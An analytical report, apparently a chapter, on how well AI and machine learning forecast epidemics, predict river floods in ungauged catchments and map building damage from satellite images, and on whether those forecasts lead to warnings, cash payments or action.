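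Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, the error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Much of the added error came from underestimating the chance that deaths would rise again. Models also tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

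Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because reported cases rise first. Ordinary surveillance data contain no such early signal for cases, and case counts lag behind infections, by about nine days among travellers to Greece. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals came to contain the actual number of cases less than half the time. Models most often predicted a rise when cases were peaking. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, the actual number of cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

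One entry, LNQ-ens1, did outperform the ensemble. It combined three machine learning models, with weights that its team chose by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the entry's success came from the models, the data or the team's judgement.

### Why clinical prediction tools failed

Researchers also built hundreds of tools to predict which patients had COVID-19 or would become seriously ill. Good ones could have helped hospitals ration beds. The third update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a *BMJ* review that Wynants and colleagues began in 2020, assessed 232 models. It described two as promising enough for further testing and recommended none for immediate use. Many of the studies had used unrepresentative patients, left out people who were still ill,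 or fitted a model too closely to a small sample.

Roberts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about machine learning for chest X-rays and CT scans in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They started with 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their quality screening, and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some teams had trained on public collections that contained duplicate images, so the same scan could appear in both the training and the test data. Others had used scans of young children as examples of patients without COVID-19, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Both flaws made the tests too easy, so the published accuracy was a poor guide to how well the tools would work in a hospital.

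### Forecasting programs written by AI

A similar problem affected the best-known recent result in epidemic forecasting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses a language model to write and improve scientific programs. The language model rewrites a program, the system scores the result, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. For COVID-19, ERA wrote forecasting models, selected among them based on accuracy over the previous six weeks, and predicted hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. Over the 2024–25 season, its average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble.

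This test used past data, and *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) found that ERA had used figures the live forecasters did not have. Hospitals often report late, and health agencies correct the totals afterwards. If a state first reports 60 admissions and later revises the number to 90, a live forecaster sees an epidemic that may be fading, while a program tested on the final data is given the true level.

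ERA outperformed the ensemble mainly where the data were later heavily revised. Its error was 31% lower than the ensemble's when the latest figure later changed by more than a quarter, but the two performed equally well when it changed by 1% or less. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430 examined, accounted for a fifth of the reported gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that ERA roughly matched the ensemble, and that this was still impressive for an automated system.

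A revised version then did well in live forecasting. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of AI-written models matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) throughout the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier test, call the live performance convincing. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the public influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a co-author of the paper and, as Google Research (2026) discloses, a consultant on the project. His involvement is less of a concern because Google had to submit its forecasts before the outcomes were known, and the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* lists Google's model among that week's entries.

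AI can therefore now do much of the work of an expert forecasting team, at least for familiar respiratory diseases in a country with plenty of data. This could matter most in places without such a team. However, the live results cover only one season, and average performance over a season does not show that the system predicts sudden changes better than its rivals.

Rankings can also change a lot from year to year. Influpaint, which adapts the technique behind AI image generators, took part in the CDC's live influenza challenge for three seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it ranked 24th of 27 models by WIS in 2023–24 and was among the top models a year later. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons of the same challenge,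 but the CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, so some of the skill probably comes from the team's experience rather than its algorithm.

The live COVID-19 results for 2024–25 were similar. In an evaluation by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, the ensemble came first. A conventional statistical model that extrapolates from recent weeks came second, with about 7% more error.

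### Language models and early warnings

Other systems use language models to make forecasts or help with them, and the evidence for these systems comes mostly from past data. PandemicLLM, described in the survey *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), converts case data, policy documents and genetic surveillance into text and predicts the category of each US state's hospitalisation trend. In principle, this lets it use information that doesn't fit in a table of numbers, such as the announcement of a new rule. But *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari and Fox, 2026) compared methods on US influenza data and found that forecasters based on language models did worse than those built for numerical data.

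*EpiGuard* (2026) uses a language model to assess the evidence and choose among conventional forecasting models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the system predicted a rise before the official outbreak notice. A single outbreak selected afterwards is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm.

Past data are an even less reliable test for language models than for other software. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to simulate how people changed their contacts during the autumn wave of 2020. The researchers withheld later hospital admissions from the forecasts, but the model may have picked up how the wave turned out from its training text, some of which was written long after 2020. The only way to fully rule this out is to test the model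 on live forecasts, made before the outcome is known.

*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning system that combines Google searches with official data to predict when outbreaks will begin and peak in each US state. An earlier version of the paper, *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, reports that in a live trial from August 2024 the system detected 98% of outbreak onsets, on average five weeks ahead. That is better than the hubs' record at turning points would suggest, but the task was easier in one respect, because influenza and RSV return nearly every winter and the time of year alone gives some warning. The system would have no past seasons of a new pandemic virus to learn from.

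In mid-November 2026, the CDC combined 46 influenza forecasts from 36 groups into an ensemble, but its *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) cautions that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend. The current season will test these forecasts because influenza began unusually early. Becker's Hospital Review's *How flu admissions compare to past seasons* reports that researchers have linked the early start to a mutation in the circulating H1N1 virus.

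### From forecast to decision

Forecasts did reach officials. The CDC used the COVID-19 ensemble in its public communications, and Lopez and colleagues note that case forecasts also went into the government's situation updates. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes weekly forecasts that researchers gave to the country's public health agencies during 2025. But officials may receive forecasts without using them, and the hubs were not designed to record what officials would have decided without a forecast. A useful forecast may also look wrong afterwards if it prompts people to take precautions.

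Officials planning months ahead have to rely on less precise forecasts. In August 2025 the CDC expected the coming winter's combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV hospital admissions to be within 20% of the previous winter's. It was 15% lower, so a hospital that planned for total demand would have done reasonably well. The forecast for COVID-19 alone was inaccurate. The agency expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 admissions per 100,000 people, but the actual peak was 2.0, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. Its scenario models did predict the timing of the peak to within about a week.

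The CDC's possible explanations include immunity from a large summer wave, the absence of a new variant that could evade that immunity, less testing in hospitals, and fewer hospitals reporting. If the share of hospitals that report falls from 90% to 60%, recorded admissions fall by about a third even if the epidemic has not changed. Forecasters can correct for this when they know which hospitals are missing. A decline in testing is harder to correct for, because hospitals have no record of the infections they didn't test for.

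Gaps in official data are common. In one weekly round of the CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported in 30 states, including California, Texas and New York, and the agency warned that this could make the forecasts less valid. In October 2025 the CDC's main respiratory data were on pause, with no update since 26 September. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) pointed readers to electronic health records and Google searches instead. Such sources can keep some forecasts going for a while, but modellers need official counts to check whether searches still track illness. Better algorithms do not remove that need, so a government that cuts testing and reporting may lose more accuracy than it can gain from AI.

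## Can AI flood forecasts give poor countries a warning service they lack?

Flood forecasting, like epidemic forecasting, depends on measurement, and many poor countries measure few of their rivers. AI models can now predict the flow of rivers that have no gauge, and Google offers such forecasts free in much of the world. The forecasts are least reliable in dry regions and for the rarest floods. They help only if a warning reaches people who have the time and money to act on it.

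### Predicting a river that nobody measures

Conventional flood models calculate how much rain soaks into the ground, how much evaporates and how much runs off into the river. Each catchment (the land that drains to a given point on a river) needs different settings, so hydrologists adjust them until the model reproduces years of river gauge readings. Where there are no readings, they have to guess the settings. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European public service, for example, borrows them from gauged catchments with a similar climate and landscape. The number of active gauges worldwide has fallen since the 1980s, according to *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues, 2026).

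A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a machine learning model that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory of it. For a river, each step is a day's weather, including rain, temperature and sunlight. In simplified form, the network updates each number in its memory by

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g,

where g is new information from today's weather, i is the share of it that the network stores, and f is the share of the old memory that it keeps. Suppose one of these numbers tracks the water in the soil, and a storm ten days ago set it to 100. If f is 0.9, about 35 remains, and the next storm will cause a flood sooner. If f is 0.5, only 0.1 remains. The network has no fixed f. It calculates f, i and g afresh each day from the weather, its own recent state and a description of the catchment, such as its slope, soil and land cover.

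Training on thousands of rivers lets the network learn how such features affect a river's response to rain. It can then make predictions for a river whose flow was not in its training data, provided that weather data and maps cover the catchment. Researchers test this by leaving some gauges out of training and comparing the model's predictions with the readings from those gauges.

The best-known result comes from *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which tested an LSTM, a type of neural network, developed at Google. For extreme floods on ungauged rivers, its forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), or more so. Google did not make the comparison alone, since staff of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which provides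 the computing for GloFAS, co-wrote the paper.

*Deep learning for cross-region streamflow and flood forecasting at a global scale* (2024) applied a related model, trained on rivers in North America and Europe, to 160 catchments in Chile. At best, it beat a constant forecast of the river's average flow, a low standard, in only 77% of them.

### How good the newest models are

Hydrologists often measure accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

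NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between the actual flow and its average).

A perfect forecast scores 1. Forecasting the average flow every day scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that.

ECMWF has since built its own LSTM. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Google's model at 1,218 gauges and reports a median NSE of 0.52, against 0.62 for Google's. RiverFormer, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, uses a transformer, the design behind language models. This lets it draw directly on any part of the past year's data instead of relying on an LSTM's running memory. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports an NSE of 0.59 at 1,033 gauges, against 0.56 for Google's published forecasts, too small a difference to show which is better. Several groups can therefore build global models of roughly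 similar accuracy.

Both teams trained and tested their models on the same gauges in different years, so neither paper retests the claim about ungauged rivers. RiverFormer's 1,033 test gauges included 738 in North America. AIFL was least accurate in Africa.

A model can also be accurate on most days and still miss floods. Taccari and colleagues checked how often AIFL correctly predicted, to the exact day, that a river would pass a given flood level. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches once every five years on average. Forecasters can work out that level from the gauge's history or from the model's own simulated history, and the choice makes a large difference:

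| Size of flood | Floods caught, model's levels | Alarms that were false, model's levels | Floods caught, gauge's levels | Alarms that were false, gauge's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Rivers without gauges have no measured history, so forecasters there have to use the model's flood levels. With those levels, AIFL rarely raised false alarms but caught only one in seven five-year floods. The test was strict about timing, counting a flood forecast a day early or late as a miss, but lenient in using weather forecasts for only one day ahead. The paper's conclusion that AIFL caught a third of 50-year floods contradicts its own results.

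There is little evidence on how well any model predicts rare floods. In the comparison by Ozer and colleagues, GloFAS did best on 20-year floods, but the data contained only 92 days of flooding on that scale, and GloFAS had the advantage of using past weather instead of forecasts.

It is also hard to judge how serious a predicted flood is without a gauge. In January 2024, AIFL predicted a flood at Straimont in Belgium six days ahead. It was at least a 20-year flood by the model's own levels, but about a five-year flood by the gauge's record.

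Flood forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they look, because weather forecasts put the rain on the wrong day. AIFL's median NSE fell below zero beyond five days ahead. Better weather forecasts would help, and AI has advanced there too. ECMWF now runs an AI weather model, AIFS, operationally, and Taccari and colleagues describe its medium-range accuracy as competitive with that of physics-based models. Google has a similar model that predicts the path and strength of cyclones. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), written by two Google executives, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones.

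### Why the Limpopo was difficult

Forecasting is harder in the Limpopo basin, which South Africa, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Mozambique share. Tlhomole and colleagues trained an LSTM on 53 gauges on the South African side. When they gave it only rainfall, the median NSE was −0.38, where zero is no better than always forecasting the average. A fuller set of weather data and descriptions of each catchment raised the median only to 0.11, and 16 gauges still scored below zero.

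The basin has at least 345 dams, so the flow depends partly on when their operators release water. Farmers also take water for irrigation, and many of the gauges record no flow for long periods. At one gauge just below a dam, adding satellite estimates of the dam's water level, which weather data alone could not supply, raised the NSE from 0.31 to 0.42.

The team trained its own model instead of testing Google's. It had about ten years of data from a single basin, and made each forecast using only the previous 30 days as input, compared with 180 for AIFL and 365 for RiverFormer. The short window may have reduced accuracy in a dry region, where soil can take months to fill with water. But the result suggests that a country with few gauges cannot easily train a good model by itself, and dams would cause problems for a global model too.

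### From forecast to warning in Bihar

Google's river forecasts now extend up to seven days ahead and cover more than two billion people in about 150 countries, according to Matias and Brandt. Far fewer people receive a warning in time. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* reports that only about one person in five used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, a state in northern India.

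Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a randomised trial of one solution, which is to have local volunteers pass on flood warnings. The trial covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. In all of them, Google's system sends an alert to Android phones when it forecasts a flood. In 160 chosen at random, trained volunteers also spread the warning by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits.

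IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes* (2025) gives early results from two flood seasons. Households in areas with volunteers received 2.4 more alerts than those in areas without them in 2022, an increase of 294%, and 3.5 more in 2023, an increase of 503%. This implies that households in areas without volunteers received fewer than one alert a season on average. In 2023, households in areas with volunteers were also 83% more likely to hear about a flood before the water arrived and 91% more likely to trust the alerts completely.

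Some households acted on the warnings. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. The figure excludes households nearer the rivers, so the average effect across all households could be smaller.

In early results, households with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which IDinsight reports as reductions of 36% and 9%. Both percentages imply a baseline of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending. Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being and were less likely to borrow, mortgage assets or draw on savings. The researchers estimate that each dollar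 spent on the programme would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe season. These figures do not include deaths, and they could still change because the trial was due to run until July 2026.

Both groups in the trial had Google's forecasts, so it measures the value of the volunteers, not how much better those forecasts were than what Bihar would otherwise have used. Bihar's own flood centre has traditionally predicted the level at one gauge from readings at another, according to UCAR's *Bihar State Flood Management Information System*. Volunteers could have spread warnings based on those predictions too. But Jagnani and Pande write in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* that Bihar lacked the technical and logistical capacity to warn people effectively, so Google's forecasts may well have added something.

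A cheaper method can work on some rivers that national forecasts don't cover. On the Ratu, which flows from Nepal into India, volunteers upstream watch a gauge and phone people downstream. Dialogue Earth reported in 2021 that such a system cost about $3,500 and that its main running cost was phone credit for the volunteers. On a small river, the calls may give only hours of notice, whereas a forecast can give days.

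### Paying people before the flood

A family that receives a warning may still be unable to afford food, transport or a safe place for its animals. Some aid agencies therefore send cash as soon as a forecast passes a set threshold. The best evidence on these payments comes from programmes that used conventional forecasts.

In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared recipients with households on the same lists that did not receive the money because they had no working account with the chosen mobile payment company. Recipients were more likely to move people and livestock to safety. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the previous day. The study was not randomised,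 and households with a working account may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on timing, from a randomised trial. In 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal, households received the same sum either within days of the flood peak or at least a month later. Before the second group was paid, the first group's food consumption score was 2.4% higher and its life satisfaction 0.18 standard deviations higher. These differences disappeared once both groups had the money. Early payment therefore spared families some hardship without leaving them worse off later. But the researchers chose all the recipients before the flood, so the trial does not measure the cost of paying the wrong villages.

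GiveDirectly, the charity that financed the rural payments in Togo, ran into that problem when it used Google's forecasts in Mozambique. In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached, the model predicted dangerous river levels, and GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages. Those villages did not flood severely, although some nearby ones flooded. The charity knew the storm would probably hit hardest much further north, but it had not enrolled anyone there. A more accurate forecast would not have solved this unless the charity had also enrolled people in more places.

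A second attempt, in Nigeria's Kogi State, went better. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that 3,250 people received $105 before the floods of October 2024 peaked, and that all 53 communities the charity had chosen flooded. About 38,000 people had applied by phone, and staff needed thousands of calls and a round of visits to confirm that 4,600 were eligible. Identity checks delayed payment to another 1,400 until after the peak. The charity also reports that weekly incomes more than doubled, but there was no control group and recipients later received another $210, so the increase provides little evidence about the value of early payment or of AI.

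Bangladesh may provide better evidence. BIGD's *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning* describes a GiveDirectly trial with 8,000 households that gives some only a warning and others a warning plus early or late cash. It lists the findings as forthcoming. GiveDirectly then planned a 2026 trial covering more than 100,000 families, according to Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike*. One group would receive about $85 before a flood, another the same amount afterwards, a third only a warning, and a fourth nothing. Payments would begin when Google's model predicted that more than half of a village would flood, and staff would check the prediction against the government's river gauges.

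This design can separate the effect of cash from that of a warning, but it cannot show whether Google's forecasts are better than the government's for choosing villages, because no group relies on the government's forecasts alone. That comparison matters in Bangladesh, which already has a dense network of gauges and its own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. In April 2026, the WFP used national rainfall and river forecasts to trigger payments there, and more than 20,000 households received the money by the next day, according to WFP (2026).

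Most of the gain in speed has come from agreeing on the trigger, the funding and the recipients in advance. In Bangladesh's severe flood of 2019, cash from the United Nations emergency fund arrived 100 days after the peak. In 2020, with these arrangements in place, most recipients got the cash before the peak. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*, the government has now arranged flood insurance and its own reserve fund for 100,229 households in three districts. Both pay out when an index passes a set level, and the World Food Programme delivers the cash.

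### Relying on a foreign provider

The case for using a free foreign service is strongest in countries with almost no flood forecasting of their own. River gauges take years to produce a useful record, and a forecasting centre needs trained staff, but a disaster agency can start consulting Google's forecasts immediately. Even forecasts that miss many floods could save lives where there are no others.

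However, finance ministries may see little reason to pay for gauges and hydrologists when forecasts are free. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since the number of gauges was falling long before these forecasts existed. Losing more gauges would also harm the AI models. AIFL was trained on data from 18,588 gauges, but only 2,003 had records recent and complete enough to test it on 2021 to 2024. With fewer gauges, forecasters will be less likely to notice a model's errors.

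A company can also withdraw a free service or start charging for it. Losing Google's forecasts would matter less than it once would have, because GloFAS is a public alternative and ECMWF designed AIFL for its own real-time forecasting. AI also did not create the dependence on outside forecasts, since Nepal's cash programme already relied on GloFAS. Agencies face a greater risk of lock-in, where a supplier becomes expensive or disruptive to replace, from the arrangements they build around a forecast. Each model has its own flood levels, so an agency that changed models would have to recalculate the thresholds that trigger its payments. It would also need another way to send alerts to people's phones.

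A country that switched between Google's model, AIFL and RiverFormer would still depend on ECMWF's weather forecasts, although Google's model also draws on American satellite and rain-gauge data. If ECMWF's forecasts stopped or badly misjudged a storm, all three models could fail together.

In most countries, a national weather, water or disaster agency is legally responsible for official warnings. Google can publish a forecast, but it cannot order an evacuation, open a shelter or close a road. Matias and Brandt write that the company works with official alert agencies in more than 100 countries. That reduces the risk of contradictory messages but does not settle what happens when Google's model predicts a flood and the national agency does not. If both warn the public separately, a false alarm from one may make people doubt the other. If only the agency warns, its staff must decide within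 hours which forecast to believe, and they need their own hydrologists and gauge readings to do so.

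## Can machine learning on satellite images show where help is needed?

After an earthquake or hurricane, officials have to decide where to send rescue teams, shelter and supplies, often before anyone has reached the worst-hit places. Machine learning can turn satellite or drone images into a map of damaged buildings within hours. These maps can help officials compare districts, but they contain too many errors to be relied on for a particular home. There is very little evidence on whether responders act differently because of them.

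### From images to a damage map

The standard method uses two images of the same place, taken before and after the disaster. The software detects the buildings in the earlier image or takes their outlines from an existing map. A neural network then compares the images and estimates the damage at each pixel, and the software combines the pixels within each outline into a single result. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, a house ten metres square covers 400 pixels. If the network marks 180 of them as damaged, the house scores 45%, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to call it damaged.

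Much of this work builds on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images from before and after disasters. *xBD* (2019), the paper that introduced it, describes more than 800,000 labelled buildings across 45,000 square kilometres. The labels have four grades: no damage, minor damage (such as missing roof tiles), major damage (such as a partly collapsed wall or roof) and destroyed. In the xView2 challenge, a competition based on the dataset, finding the buildings counted for 30% of the score and grading their damage for 70%, according to *xFBD* (2022).

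Both parts of the competition used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a damage map, precision is the share of flagged buildings that really are damaged, and recall is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect map scores 1, and a low value for either P or R pulls the score down.

### Disasters the model has not seen

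A high score on xBD is weak evidence that a model will do well in the next disaster. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the standard test images come from disasters that also appear in the training data. A model can therefore be trained on damaged roofs in one town and tested on other roofs in the same town. In a new disaster, the buildings and the kind of damage are different, and often the camera and viewing angle are too. This difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on, called distribution shift, also made Togo's phone data less useful as they aged.

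*Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026), for example, trained a model on images of Joplin, Missouri, after a tornado and applied it to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Many Jamaican houses have tiled roofs next to paved terraces, which were not in the Joplin images. Further training on labelled Jamaican images improved the results, but the model still measured damage less accurately in some places than in Joplin, largely because the damaged patches were small.

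Researchers can measure the problem by keeping whole disasters out of the training data. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) trained eight models on drone images from six disasters and tested them on images from four others. The best model had an average F1 of 0.55 across five categories, compared with 0.18 for random guessing.

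Newer systems may cope better with unfamiliar disasters. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) reports that its system, SIREN, transferred to three real disasters outside its training data with no extra training. But three disasters is a small sample, and *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) still describes unseen events and regions as an open difficulty.

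Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab avoids much of the problem by training a new model for each disaster. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the lab's platform, which analysts can use without writing code. An analyst outlines some damaged and intact buildings on the new image, and the software trains a small model on that scene alone. One round takes an hour or two. In a faster version, a general-purpose vision model first converts the image of each building into a list of numbers, and the analyst labels a few buildings to show which patterns indicate damage. On xBD, labels for 5% of the training buildings were enough to match a conventional network trained on all of them. Both versions work without an image from before the disaster, but they need a person who can recognise the damage.

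### Speed and accuracy in real disasters

The lab has used HASTE and its earlier methods in 31 disasters since 2023. After the wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, satellite images became available at 9 a.m. and the lab delivered its map by 1 p.m. After Hurricane Melissa, it assessed about 2,300 square kilometres of Jamaica. Robinson and colleagues report these results:

| Disaster | Precision | Recall | Checked against |
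|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, 2023 | 86% | 80% | Field survey |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, 2023 | 96% | 99% | Images |
| Melissa, Black River, 2025 | 82% | 96% | Images |
| Melissa, Montego Bay, 2025 | 71% | 86% | Images |
| Melissa, St. Elizabeth, 2025 | 91% | 76% | Images |

In four of the five cases, people checked the model by looking at the images and labelling a sample of buildings. This shows whether the model's results match a human observer's, but it cannot reveal damage that the images don't show.

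Checks on the ground after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye were less favourable. Microsoft had mapped four cities using images from the first three days and estimated that 3,800 buildings were damaged. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared this map and one from Google with the condition of 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Each map identified only three of the seven damaged facilities. Microsoft's map identified all three damaged hospitals, which the researchers had assessed using satellite images, but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, which they had assessed using reports from the ground. Seven facilities are too few for a firm estimate, but the results suggest that the maps look more accurate than they are when checked against images.

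Experts still do most official mapping by eye, including at the European Union's Copernicus emergency service and UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre. Copernicus can produce a map within a few hours of getting the images, according to Cioppa and colleagues, but the work is expensive and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* reports that Copernicus covered 20 areas in Türkiye, mostly by city block instead of by building. AI's main advantage is therefore that it can quickly grade every building in a large city. It does not make the images arrive sooner. In Türkiye, the Microsoft and Copernicus maps both relied on images from 7 February, the day after the earthquakes, or later.

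Manual maps also miss many collapsed buildings. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared the Copernicus map with the Turkish environment ministry's ground survey. The two agreed on whether a building had collapsed in 96.1% of cases, yet Copernicus missed 50.3% of the collapsed buildings. Agreement was high because most buildings were standing. If 4% of buildings have collapsed, a map that marks every building as standing is 96% accurate. The ministry's data may have been preliminary, and the two surveys may have defined collapse differently, so the true miss rate could be lower.

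A larger comparison in Türkiye found that people and software performed similarly. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) tested three maps based on ordinary satellite photographs, some made by machine learning and some by eye, against ground observations. Their F1 scores were only 0.15 to 0.24 out of a possible 1.

Ground surveys still provide the best evidence about individual buildings, but they are slow. Engineers took about three weeks to inspect Mexico City after its 2017 earthquake, and the preliminary assessment in Türkiye took more than a month, according to *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery* (2024).

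The first damage maps appeared within days of the earthquakes in Venezuela on 24 June 2026, but estimates of the damage varied widely. By 26 June, Microsoft had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar, as Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reported. A day later, CR Hoy's *Mapa en 3D revela dimensión de catástrofe en La Guaira* (2026) cited a Microsoft map showing damage to almost 30% of buildings in La Guaira. Robinson and colleagues later put the figure at 12% for the wider La Guaira coast, or 8,400 buildings. NASA estimated that 58,000 buildings were damaged or destroyed, according to CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026). These figures may all be reasonable for different areas and definitions of damage, but an official who saw only the headline numbers could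 not have known which to use for planning.

### Why most flagged buildings may be intact

Suppose an earthquake destroys 5% of a city's 100,000 buildings. A model finds 80% of the destroyed buildings but also wrongly flags 5% of the others (false positives).

| | Flagged as destroyed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Not destroyed | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
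| Total | 8,750 | 91,250 | 100,000 |

The map marks 8,750 buildings as destroyed, of which only 4,000 (46%) are. The model rarely mistakes a standing building for a destroyed one, but there are 19 times as many standing buildings as destroyed ones. If the earthquake had destroyed half the city, 94% of the buildings flagged by the same model would have been destroyed, compared with 14% if it had destroyed 1% of the city.

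A map's precision in one disaster therefore does not reliably predict its precision in the next. Microsoft's map of Black River had a precision of 82%, but an estimated 62% of the buildings large enough to assess were damaged. If the sample used to check the map was representative, the map must have flagged about a third of the intact buildings. With the same error rates in a city where 5% of buildings were damaged, only about 13% of the flagged buildings would be damaged.

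Such a map can still show which districts need help most. If two districts have 10,000 buildings each, and the earthquake destroys 20% of the buildings in the first and 1% in the second, then with the error rates in the table the map flags 2,000 buildings in the first district and 575 in the second. The map puts the districts in the right order, but it greatly understates the difference, since the first district has 20 times as many destroyed buildings and only 3.5 times as many flags.

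Officials who know the error rates can also correct the total. The model would flag 5,000 buildings across the city even if none were destroyed, and each destroyed building adds 0.75 flags on average (0.80 − 0.05). The corrected estimate is (8,750 − 5,000) / 0.75 = 5,000, which is the true number. HASTE makes a similar correction after an analyst checks a sample of buildings. For Black River, it estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000.

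Some evidence from Türkiye suggests that maps work better over areas than for single buildings. When Ramachandran and colleagues rated each health facility by the damage in the surrounding eighth of a square kilometre, Microsoft's map identified five of the seven damaged facilities instead of three, but it also raised more false alarms. The correction above, however, assumes the error rates are the same everywhere. If thick cloud covers one district, or its houses look different from those in the model's training data, the ranking itself can be wrong.

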